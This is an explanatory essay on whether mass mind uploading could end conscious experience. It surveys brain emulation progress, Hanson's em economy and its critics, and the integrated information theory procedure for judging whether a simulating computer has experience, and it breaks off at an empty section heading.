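# Mass mind uploading and the possible unnoticed end of conscious experience

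## What an upload is, and which theories deny it experience

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a living brain to a computer. Most proposals rely on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the signal processing of one particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. An upload is a person's emulation, regarded as that person's successor. The economist Robin Hanson, who has described an economy of uploads, calls one an "em". Nobody has uploaded a human being, and as of October 2026 nobody has emulated the brain of any mammal. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what the result would be. Some expect a good enough emulation to feel pain and see colours as the original did. Others expect it to behave just as the original would have but feel nothing, because they think feeling depends on what a system physically is as well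 as on what it does. If they are right and all of humanity came to exist only as emulations, no human experience would remain.

### From a brain to a running model

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical steps toward brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the field's progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, the internal causes that produced them. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's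 brain would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that it had none.

Work on an emulation begins with preserving and scanning a brain. Researchers currently fix the dead brain with chemicals so its structure holds, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them with an electron microscope, which can resolve individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people proofread the traces to correct mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. But electron microscopes capture little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy may fill that gap by swelling the tissue with a polymer until a light microscope can make out the synapses, while keeping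 molecular labels in place.

Modellers next write equations for the cells. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest kinds, adds up its inputs, loses some of the accumulated charge over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Model synapses can have fixed strengths or change with use, but a model with only fixed synapses cannot learn as a brain does. Many of the numbers in these equations cannot be worked out from the wiring alone, so modellers also want recordings of the living brain's activity to set them and to test the finished model. Finally, programmers connect the model to a robot or to a simulated body in a virtual world, so that light or touch drives its sensory neurons and its motor output moves the limbs. They then compare its behaviour with the original's.

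It is not yet known how much biology a faithful model must contain. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, neuromodulators and direct electrical contacts between neurons among the things that might matter, and they treat this as a question only experiments can answer.

### Destructive, nondestructive and gradual uploading

A scan of the kind just described destroys the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this destructive uploading and reports a widespread view that it may be the first form to become feasible. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original person alive alongside the upload. It would need a way to record the activity of individual neurons and synapses from outside the skull, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. Little has changed since. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that brain scanners and scalp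 electrodes are too imprecise to pick out single neurons, and they expect single-cell recording in mammalian brains to reach only some of the cells for the foreseeable future.

Gradual replacement swaps the working parts of a brain for artificial equivalents, one at a time. In the version Chalmers discusses, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour and connections, and takes over from it. Robots replace the other neurons in the same way, over hours or years, until no biological neurons are left. The person's behaviour never changes, because each new part does what the old one did. No one can build such robots, but philosophers use the case in the best-known argument that an upload would have experience.

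### The state of the work in late 2026

The adult fruit fly's brain is the largest with a complete connectome. Dorkenwald and colleagues published the map in *Nature* in 2024. It covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses of one female fly, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the proofreading at 33 person-years. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and inferred from each neuron's likely transmitter whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They fitted only one parameter, a scaling factor for all synapses, using a known feeding circuit. The model had no body. Its predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments on real flies in 91% of 164 cases.

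In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced in March that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had connected this brain model to a physically simulated fly, and called the result "a real uploaded animal". In the demonstration, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, then walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), a technical account published two days later, makes more cautious claims. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into sensory neuron activity, updates the brain model, reads the activity of a handful of descending neurons and passes the result to the body. Descending neurons carry commands from brain to body, and a fly has over a thousand of them. The leg movements come from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate walking flies, and the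 team set the links between neurons and movements partly by hand. The visual input hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, learning and hormonal change are largely absent, so the fly cannot form long-term memories.

The demonstration showed that a brain model built from a connectome can run in a loop with a body and switch among a few behaviours, but not, as Eon Systems acknowledges, that wiring alone is enough to recover how a fly behaves. Andregg credited the uploaded fly with 91% behavioural accuracy, but that is the score of Shiu's bodiless model, and the technical account reports no separate test of the fly with its body. Shiu belongs to the Eon team and co-wrote the 2025 review, so the published assessments come from people close to the model. The word "upload" is also a stretch for a brain map from one fly in a body modelled on another. A map published in *Nature* on 8 June 2026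 narrows one gap by covering the fly's entire nervous system and its interactions with the rest of the body, as The Transmitter reports in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

Mammals are much further off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest human piece is a similar size, roughly a millionth of a brain, and researchers had fully proofread 104 of its about 16,000 neurons. Simulations at human scale exist, but they don't copy any particular person's brain. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 review, describes a 2024 simulation from Fudan University with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors at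 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of biological time. Its makers had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

Estimates of the cost of a complete mouse connectome differ by a factor of about a hundred. In 2023 the British charity Wellcome put the imaging at $200–300 million and the proofreading at $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates the labour at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time and recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Schons's essay now puts the cost at about $100 million and the time at about five years. Three advances account for the difference: expansion microscopy, Google software that proofreads automatically, and protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so that a program can match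 its fragments. The barcodes come from E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, had already claimed on E11 Bio's behalf that a hundredfold saving was possible within five years, so the two forecasts are not independent.

Nobody has yet tried the method on anything near a whole brain. E11 Bio's published demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, less than one forty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and a human brain is some 3,000 times larger than a mouse's. In *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, Collins (2026) still considered existing methods too slow for entire mammalian brains and a map of the human brain a distant goal. Schons thinks it plausible that people now alive will see a human brain running on a computer, though in decades rather than years.

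Anyone who will die before then could reach uploading only as a preserved brain. Preservation organisations either cool the body with chemicals that limit ice formation or fix the tissue with aldehydes, which lock its proteins in place. They report having preserved several hundred people so far, none of whom has been revived. For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025. The physicians imagined a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain structure later proved intact down to the synapses and the distribution of key biomolecules. They gave a median probability of 25.5% that much of the information behind long-term memory and personality was still there, so that revival might be technologically possible even in the distant future.

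That figure assumes excellent preservation, so it is a poor guide to the chances of someone who dies in an ordinary hospital bed. On a plainer question in the same survey, 47.0% found it implausible that preservation could lead to any form of revival and 27.9% found it plausible. Neuroscientists in an earlier survey gave a median estimate of 40% for preservation under ideal conditions. Physicians who knew more about the procedures gave higher estimates, which may reflect knowledge or prior enthusiasm. One of the physician survey's three authors works for a foundation devoted to preservation. The physicians' estimates also concerned only stored information, so a physician could have answered 100% and still believed that an upload made from that information would feel nothing.

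### Experience, identity and value

When a person bites into a lemon, receptors on the tongue fire, saliva flows and the face puckers. The person also tastes sourness. That taste is an example of experience, or phenomenal consciousness, as are the ache of a stubbed toe, the look of a red door and the dread before an exam. A system has experience if there is something it is like to be that system. A thermostat registers cold and switches on the heating, but hardly anyone thinks it feels chilly. An unconscious upload would also respond without feeling, though in far more elaborate ways. It would pucker its simulated face at a simulated lemon, complain of the taste and recall other lemons, all without experiencing any sourness. Some writers call such a being a zombie.

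Chalmers remarks that there is no "consciousness meter", an instrument that would detect experience directly. He adds that a full physical description of a mouse does not appear to reveal what it is like to be the mouse, or whether it is like anything. Progress in emulation therefore does not show whether an upload has experience. Zanichelli and colleagues set consciousness aside as outside the scope of a technical review. Andregg is confident that the fly is an uploaded animal, but writes that nobody knows what its experience is.

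An upload could be fully conscious without being the same person as the original. Chalmers illustrates this by imagining a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. The duplicate would have the same kind of conscious states, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the duplicate, Chalmers would be dead. Philosophers who tie a person's survival to a living brain or organism will regard destructive uploading as death. Those who tie it to the continuity of memory and character are more likely to regard it as survival, at least if they accept that the upload has experience. On a third view, a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, so the answer may depend on whether the biological original is still alive. Chalmers leans towards optimism about survival but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before undergoing the procedure.

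Whether mass uploading would end human experience depends only on whether uploads have experience, not on whether their existence has value. Chalmers thinks that a life without consciousness would have much less meaning and value. Someone else might value the knowledge, art and institutions that unconscious uploads kept going, or might care that a person's projects were finished, no matter who finished them. These disagreements would persist even if everyone knew which systems have experience.

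### Functionalism and substrate dependence

Functionalism is the view that experience depends on a system's functional organisation, whatever the system is made of. This organisation is the pattern of causal relations among the system's inputs, internal states and outputs. Computational functionalism is a more specific version, which says that running the right computation is enough for experience. Chalmers concludes that uploads almost certainly can be conscious if functionalism is correct, and he thinks functionalist views are closer to the truth than biological ones. A functionalist can still doubt that a particular upload is conscious. If the organisation that matters includes processes in glial cells, for example, a model that leaves them out may have the wrong organisation however well it talks.

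On a substrate-dependent theory, two systems that do the same things can differ in experience because they are physically different. One such theory is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It identifies experience with the cause-effect structure of a physical system that acts on itself as a whole, and Φ (phi) measures how far the system's causal powers exceed those of its parts taken separately. The theory applies to the hardware, so emulating a brain does not reproduce its experience unless the machine's own physical parts are suitably connected. IIT's proponents deny that a conventional computer running an emulation would have anything like human experience. They accept that neuromorphic hardware might, because its physical elements connect and act on one another roughly as neurons do.

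Biological naturalism holds that experience depends on properties of living brains that running a program does not reproduce. The philosopher John Searle named the view, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a recent version that ties experience closely to life. Supporters disagree about which properties matter and whether any artificial system could have them, but they agree that an emulation of a person on an ordinary computer would lack them, even if it matched the person's behaviour exactly.

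There is no consensus on IIT, biological naturalism or functionalism. But if either of the substrate-dependent theories, IIT or biological naturalism, is true, and humans come to exist only as emulations on conventional computers, human experience would end. The emulations would still work, talk and report that they felt as they always had.

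## How humans could come to exist only as emulations

Uploads could take over from humans only if there were a great many of them, and there is an economic reason why there might be. Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), worked out what would follow if cheap brain emulation arrived before any other kind of human-level artificial intelligence (AI). The book expands on an argument from *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). Hanson put the chance that events would match his description exactly at much less than one in a thousand, but he expected the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures where his assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall. This section follows Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* in treating the book as a vivid prototype from the middle of a range of similar futures.

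### One worker, copied many times

In Hanson's 1994 example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She doesn't care either way about having a double, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy would start with no possessions, but it would already know the trade, so it could go to work at once and pay off a loan for its hardware. Further copies are worth making as long as lawyers earn more than the least she would accept. Each copy adds to the supply and pushes pay down, and the copying stops only when pay reaches the lowest wage that some capable uploaded lawyer will take. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them are copies of one woman, and many human lawyers are out of work. A few willing uploads are enough to bring this about, provided they can't band together to keep wages up, and any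 others who refuse lose their jobs.

Uploads would also take over trades that none of them had practised, because a lender could finance copies who intend to learn them, but this would take longer. Hanson expected human janitors to keep their jobs longer than human programmers, since early uploads would have crude bodies.

Selection then pushes wages lower. Uploads who will work for less, and who value life even when it is hard, make more copies, so eventually the whole population has the values of the few originals who would accept the worst terms. Wages can fall as far as the cost of running a copy, meaning its computer hardware, energy, cooling and space. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson predicts that wages will barely cover this cost. He expects most uploads to be copies of the best few hundred humans, and most to be "spurs", copies that last only a few hours before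 they end or retire. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander describes an employer who lets an uploaded surgeon have one good night's sleep and saves the result. The surgeon operates until she tires, then the employer deletes her and starts a fresh copy from the saved version for the next patient.

### Speed, growth and a short era

Ems can run faster than brains if someone pays for the hardware, and Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. At that speed an hour's flight would feel like about forty days, which is one reason he expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities. Ems would need small physical bodies to move as fast as they think. In 1994 he calculated that a body 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times as fast as a human's, with a brain that draws 16 watts, and that it would glow in air.

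The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson thinks an em economy would double every few weeks, and his book uses one month as its working figure. His first argument is that factories can already make as many machines as they contain in one to three months, so little would limit growth if skilled labour could be copied too. His second is that farming societies grew much faster than foraging societies, and industrial societies much faster again, so another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

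The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book on Econlib and called this its "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, natural resources and many other bottlenecks to slow growth, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Monthly doubling for one year would multiply world output by about 4,000, so the bottlenecks would have to be overcome very quickly, one after another. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. Sandberg finds it a robust conclusion that growth should speed up a great deal when money can buy a new worker as easily as a new machine, whether the worker is an em or an AI. This is good support for fast growth in general, but only weak support for any particular doubling time.

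In Hanson's account, the whole era lasts a year or two by the calendar, or one or two thousand years of history for emulations running at a thousand times human speed. He doesn't claim to know what comes next.

### Humans in retirement

All humans soon have to retire in this economy, because ems do nearly every job better and more cheaply. As a group, though, humans become rich, because they owned the land, shares, bonds and patents from which the em economy grew, and their holdings grow with it. Alexander describes them as a doddering aristocracy, able to spend on a cheeseburger what would keep thousands of ems in luxury for life. People who own nothing except their ability to work don't share in this wealth, so Hanson recommends that everyone acquire assets or insurance beforehand. His 1994 essay suggests letting people sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for shares in a mutual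 fund.

Biological humans survive in Hanson's scenario. They live away from the em cities, vastly outnumbered and mostly comfortable. Few of them have uploaded, since nearly all ems descend from a few hundred originals. Even if no em felt anything, these retired humans would still be conscious. For humans to exist only as emulations, something else would have to remove the biological ones.

### Voluntary conversion

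Humans might end their own biological existence by uploading. The most obvious motive is a longer life. An upload can save backups, and if an accident destroys its body and brain, someone can install the latest backup in new ones. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he was already too old to found a successful clan of ems, but would love to see their world and "have a better chance at immortality". In his 1994 essay, he recommends that people who want immortality upload, refuse to make copies, and live on investments.

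Income would give most people little reason to upload. The first few copied workers would take the well-paid jobs and the remaining jobs would pay next to nothing, so an ordinary person who uploaded to find work would probably not find any. Low living costs might attract more people. Alexander imagines an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has $10 in savings. At a thousandth of normal speed it costs ten cents a year, which its savings would cover forever in a bond paying 1%. The em would experience about one week every twenty years, but it would never have to work again.

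Some people would also upload to keep up with nonbiological systems. Chalmers thinks that humans who want to match their speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either piece by piece or through a scan.

One essayist describes three "zombie universes" that could follow if digital people turned out to have no experience. In "consensual extinction", every human chooses to upload. In "malicious extinction", digital minds defeat biological humans in a conflict over space or resources. In "tragic curtailment", a small biological population survives, either in luxury or as servants of the machines, beside an enormous population that feels nothing. The essayist contrasts these with a good outcome, in which unconscious digital workers do the dull jobs and humans live better than ever.

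Of the three zombie universes, only consensual extinction could happen without anyone losing a fight or being left behind. It is most likely in a society where virtual life is clearly more pleasant than physical life and almost everyone believes that uploads feel. But nearly everyone would have to upload. Alexander imagines Amish-like enclaves whose members live off their investments and ignore the machine economy. People who doubted that uploads feel would be the most likely to stay there, and as long as they had children, biological humanity would continue.

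### Expropriation

Ems could also take what humans own, though Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they would not. Ems and humans would rely on the same courts, banks and governments, so ems who robbed one group of owners would make everyone's property less safe. Retired ems would have particular reason to object, because they too would be slow and living on savings. Hanson's 1994 essay compares uploads to short people, who do not rise up one night and kill the tall because they have tall friends and know that another group, such as the blond, might be next. For the same reasons, Hanson warned against segregating uploads or treating them as property.

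Caplan answers that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. If the risk in each generation is *p*, the risk over *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 0.5% risk per generation reaches about 40% after 100 generations. But at Hanson's typical speed, a human year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years, so the risk is about 18%. To reach 100 generations in a human year, ems would have to run 2,500 times as fast as humans, or a generation would have to last only ten years.

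The correction weakens Caplan's argument without refuting it. At the lower rate, the risk over a two-year era would still be about 33%, far more than most people would accept for the loss of everything they own. The result depends much more on the risk per generation and the length of a generation, which nobody knows how to estimate. Caplan picked 0.5% per generation as a small number for the sake of argument. At 0.05%, the risk over 100 generations would be less than 5%. It is also unclear what would count as a generation of ems. Hanson expects a long-lived em to work for perhaps a subjective century. If generations were that long, a human year would contain only ten of them, and the risk over that year would be about 5%. Caplan also assumes that each generation faces the same risk independently of the last. A settlement that had held for several centuries might instead be more stable than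 a new one, or less stable because nobody remembered why it was agreed to.

In his reply, Hanson does not dispute the arithmetic, but he says that Caplan misreads him as offering more reassurance than he can. He writes that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that even if humans survive the era he can say little about what happens to them afterwards. Caplan still complains, in a post titled *The Age of Em* on his blog Bet On It, that the argument has gone unanswered. He says it implies that humans are "likely to be wiped out" within a year, but his own figure of 40% is too low for "likely". He does not expect this to happen, because he thinks employers would copy only the most docile workers, so ems would own nothing and obey. He objects that Hanson cannot assume ems are as independent as people and also count on them to leave human property alone for thousands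 of years.

Other critics think uploads could displace biological humans with much less than a revolt. A contributor to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* expects clever uploads to find a way to take all of biological humans' income, leaving them to live on welfare or die out. Uploads might do this lawfully. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" would need rethinking once a voter could be copied. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources", which could arise because mass-produced minds would collectively benefit so much from those resources. If the public accepted such claims, humans might hand over their wealth because they thought it fair. A widespread belief that uploads have feelings would therefore make this route easier, and would also make people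 more willing to upload.

### Slow decline

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that the share of income humans control slowly falls. His 1994 essay had already told readers who did not want to be copied many times to get used to the idea of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Humans can grow richer even as their share falls if total income doubles every month, so the falling share would not by itself make anyone poor or childless. The human population shrinks only if people have too few children to replace themselves.

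Low birth rates alone would take a long time to end biological humanity. If every generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would take about thirty generations, or roughly 900 years, to fall below a million. Hanson's em era would have ended long before then, so low birth rates could finish off biological humanity only in a later period that his economics doesn't cover. Throughout the decline, the remaining families would depend on whoever controlled the land and the energy supply. Low birth rates could also combine with the other routes. If each generation also lost some people to uploading, the population would shrink faster, and a small population is easier to rob.

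### Whether the book assumes that ems are conscious

Hanson's economic analysis applies whether or not ems feel anything. People who discuss ems usually ask whether one would be conscious or would be the same person as the original, but the book sets these questions aside to study how ems would live together. His 1994 essay shows why he can do so. Some will doubt that an upload feels anything, he wrote, but many will believe it does, because it must act like the original and so must act as if it feels. Wages, loans and the decision to copy depend only on what uploads do. An unconscious copy of the contract lawyer would therefore still judge its life worth living, sign for the loan and start work.

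Caplan thinks that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind", because Hanson writes almost nothing about the lives of biological humans and calls ems the reader's descendants. He suggests that a truly neutral author would have given humans and ems half the book each. Hanson calls this a complaint about language and emphasis. He says that nobody could read a book that kept replacing the word "people" with a disclaimer about machines that act like humans, and that too little happens to biological humans in the em era to fill half a book. Caplan finds that last claim bizarre, since by Hanson's own account humans become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight. He wants to know how happy they will be, how many children they will have, and what will become of religion and politics. He argues that losing interest in them makes sense only if the trillions of ems are conscious.

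This criticism doesn't undermine Hanson's predictions, which don't require ems to be conscious. It is a stronger objection to his evaluation of the em world. He advises readers who dislike that world to look at it from the point of view of its typical residents, and to "see what they enjoy and what fills them with pride". This advice makes sense only if ems are conscious, because an unconscious em would feel neither enjoyment nor pride. According to the Future of Life Institute, Hanson expects ems to think and feel just as we do. Caplan, by Hanson's account, does not think robots can be conscious. Their disagreement about how much space the retirees deserve is therefore at least partly a disagreement about consciousness.

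### If AI arrives first

The em economy depends on emulation coming before human-level AI of other kinds. Hanson, a former AI researcher, defended this order with an informal poll. He asked people who had worked in a branch of AI for at least twenty years how far their field had come towards human ability in that time, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace the rest would take two to four centuries, whereas he thought the scanning, cell models and cheap computers needed for ems would probably be ready within about a century. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he calculated that if ems appeared halfway through a three-century wait for AI, ten economic doublings would remain before AI arrived, and an economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months.

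Alexander objected that Hanson had applied a stricter standard to AI than to ems. In published surveys, hundreds of AI researchers had estimated that human-level AI was less than fifty years away, but Hanson preferred to rely on his own conversations. For brain emulation he relied on enthusiasts and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked any neuroscientists when it might be achieved. Alexander also argued that engineers seldom succeed by copying biology, since they built cars without imitating muscle and aeroplanes without flapping wings.

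Developments in the decade since have fit Alexander's view better. The best whole-brain models are still of fly brains, while AI systems have taken over a growing range of skilled work. Hanson has since allowed for another order of events. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he writes that an economy dominated by AI is the most likely cause of the next great speed-up, perhaps in the form of brain emulations "but perhaps also in more alien forms".

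If AI comes first, employers would not need a million copies of a contract lawyer, and the population explosion that makes ems so numerous may never start. But some people would still want to upload to avoid death, which is why several hundred people's bodies or brains are already in storage. Capable AI might also bring the technology closer, as automatic proofreading has already cut the expected cost of brain maps. It would strengthen the motive Chalmers describes, because humans would have faster minds to keep up with. This path to an all-emulation humanity would not need an em economy. It would be slower than Hanson's and depend on billions of separate decisions, with perhaps one upload for each person instead of trillions of copies of a few.

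### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes another way that conscious experience could vanish. He imagines a technologically advanced society, full of intricate and intelligent structures, in which no being is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander reads him as worrying that consciousness may not be the most economically productive way to run a mind. If so, competition would favour minds with less and less consciousness.

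Editing ems could eventually produce workers that are not conscious. Hanson expects ems or their owners to make small edits to em minds, for instance to suppress sexual desire, which takes time away from work. Alexander expects far more extensive changes. He foresees permanent doses of simulated stimulants and employers with a switch to their workers' reward centres, until an em can no longer think, or want to think, about anything but its task. He isn't sure what it would mean to call such a worker conscious. Hanson is more sceptical. When a reader of Caplan's review proposed that employers would keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that can be cut out to do this while the rest keeps working.

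Minds in Bostrom's scenario lose experience because competition changes how they work. That could happen even if functionalism is true and the first ems felt everything their originals did. The change would probably be noticeable, since the edited workers would stop joking, falling in love or wanting a holiday. If copying fails to carry experience over, the loss happens at the moment of uploading, and it affects a retired em in a virtual villa as much as a surgeon. No one edits these ems, and they go on joking, falling in love and taking holidays. A law against tampering with em minds would guard against Bostrom's outcome but not this one, which depends on whether a computer that reproduces a brain's workings also reproduces its experience.

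## Why integrated information theory denies experience to a simulated brain

Integrated information theory (IIT) offers the most precise reason so far for thinking that an uploaded person would feel nothing. Its proponents have a mathematical procedure for judging whether a physical system has experience, and they have applied it to a small computer that perfectly simulates another system. The simulated system scored highly, while the computer scored almost nothing. How much this should worry someone considering an upload depends on how the procedure works, whether a result for 117 simple units also holds for a machine simulating a brain, and how strong the evidence for the theory is.

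### From experience to physical requirements

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts with experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain and look for the processes that accompany experience. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) begin from the fact that experience exists and list five properties, called axioms, that they think every experience must have. From each axiom they infer a postulate, a matching requirement on any physical system that has experience. The postulates concern cause-effect power, the capacity to affect something and to be affected by something. Researchers can test for this power by changing one part of a system and observing what happens to the others.

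| Axiom | Every experience... | So the physical system must... |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is this experience and no other | pick out one past state and one next state by being in its present state |
| Integration | is one whole, so that nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right | do this as a whole, so that cutting it into parts loses something |
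| Exclusion | has definite borders | consist of one definite set of units |
| Composition | has structure, such as a left side next to a right side | contain smaller groups of units with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

According to IIT, the form of a conscious system's cause-effect structure determines what its experience is like, and the structure's total size determines how much experience there is.

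The philosopher Tim Bayne has argued that several of IIT's axioms are either not self-evident or too vague to support the postulates. Others could accept the axioms and still doubt their translation into postulates. They might think a unified experience can rest on a loosely connected machine, just as a novel can have a single plot although nothing binds the ink on one page to the ink on the next. IIT's proponents offer the translation as the best explanation of the features of experience, to be tested in people, and don't claim to have proved it.

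### Calculating integrated information

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, sets out the current version of the procedure. It begins with a list of the system's physical units, such as neurons or transistors, each either on or off. The researcher sets the units to every possible combination of on and off and records how likely each next combination is. The resulting table, the transition probability matrix, shows how the units affect one another, regardless of what anyone uses the system for.

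The next step is to work out how the system's present state, *s*, affects its next state. For each possible next state *n*, the researcher multiplies p(*n* | *s*), the probability that *n* follows *s*, by log₂ [p(*n* | *s*) / p(*n*)], where p(*n*) is the average probability of *n* over all the present states the system could have been in. The *n* with the highest product is the effect that *s* specifies. A similar calculation over possible past states gives the cause that *s* specifies, *r*.

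The researcher now cuts the system into parts and replaces whatever travelled along the severed connections with random noise. A cut can work in one direction only, blocking what a part receives but not what it sends. Two formulas measure the damage:

φ(effect) = p(*n* | *s*) × log₂ [ p(*n* | *s*) / q(*n* | *s*) ]

φ(cause) = p(*r* | *s*) × log₂ [ p(*s* | *r*) / q(*s* | *r*) ]

In both, q is the same probability as the p above it, recalculated after the cut. The term p(*s* | *r*) is the probability that *r* leads to *s*, and p(*r* | *s*) is the probability that *r* came before *s*, if every past state was equally likely to begin with. The logarithm counts how many times the cut halves the probability. Multiplying by the first term gives less credit to unreliable causes and effects. If a cut makes the specified state more likely, the damage counts as zero. The unit is the intrinsic bit, or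 ibit. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish it from the ordinary bit, which measures how much an outside observer learns.

The smaller of the two values is the damage done by that cut. A system is only as unified as its weakest point, so the procedure searches all possible cuts for the weakest. Cuts that sever many connections tend to do more damage, so the procedure compares each cut's damage with the maximum possible for a cut of that kind. The actual damage at the weakest cut is the system's integrated information, φs (small phi, with *s* for system).

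The researcher repeats all this for every group of units in the system. The group with the highest φs is called a complex, and on IIT it is a subject of experience. The search then continues among the remaining units, so a large system may turn out to contain many separate complexes. Each complex has its own cause-effect structure. Any smaller group of units inside the complex that has an irreducible cause and effect of its own adds a "distinction", with a value φd, and overlaps between distinctions add "relations", each with a value φr. The sum of these values is Φ:

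Φ = Σφd + Σφr

φs determines where a subject of experience begins and ends, and Φ measures how much experience it has. Φ can grow very fast when units are densely connected in varied ways. Chandaria and colleagues compare two six-unit networks. The one wired mostly in a single direction has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, and the other, a lattice with many loops, has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

Nobody can carry out this calculation for a brain, because the number of states doubles with each added unit and the number of groups and cuts to check also grows very rapidly. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, acknowledges that the full mathematics is feasible only for very small networks. Marshall and colleagues warn that nobody has systematically checked the existing approximations against the exact values, so they cannot be used to test the theory. Even if a computer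 did calculate a brain's Φ, it would not gain that Φ by doing so. The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) stresses that the algorithm is a measuring tool and that, according to IIT, consciousness is not an algorithm.

### Two units and a program

The smallest useful example has two units, A and B. At each step, A copies B's last state and B copies A's. If A is on and B is off, they switch at the next step and keep swapping forever.

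The present state makes the next one certain, so p(*n* | *s*) is 1. Averaged over the four possible present states, the same next state has a probability of 1/4, so the present state carries log₂ 4, or 2 ibits, of information about the next. Cutting the connection from B to A leaves A's next state to chance, which lowers the probability of the correct next state to 1/2 and loses 1 ibit. Cutting both connections lowers it to 1/4 and loses 2 ibits. Both cuts lose 1 ibit per severed connection, so by this measure neither is a less damaging way to divide the pair. The same holds backwards in time. The pair therefore has a φs of at least 1 ibit and forms a single complex. Neither unit could be a complex alone, because neither acts on itself.

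Suppose a computer produces the same sequence by running a program. It stores the present state in a two-bit register. A read-only table lists the next state for each of the four possible states. A selector looks up the row for the present state, and a clock controls when the register stores the result. The register shows the same on-off swapping as the pair.

The table and the clock act on the register, but neither the register nor the selector acts on the table or the clock. A cut that blocks influence from the register and selector back to the table and clock therefore changes nothing, so q equals p, the logarithm is zero and φs is zero. According to IIT, the computer as a whole has no experience, however complicated its table. Loading different rows into the table would change the rule the register follows but would not create any path back to the clock. In a computer that can rewrite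 its own program memory, other parts could act on the table, but still not on the clock.

Even if the machine as a whole has zero integrated information, parts of it could still form complexes. The register and the selector affect each other, so they might form a small one. Ruling out a rich complex requires searching every part.

### The 117-unit computer

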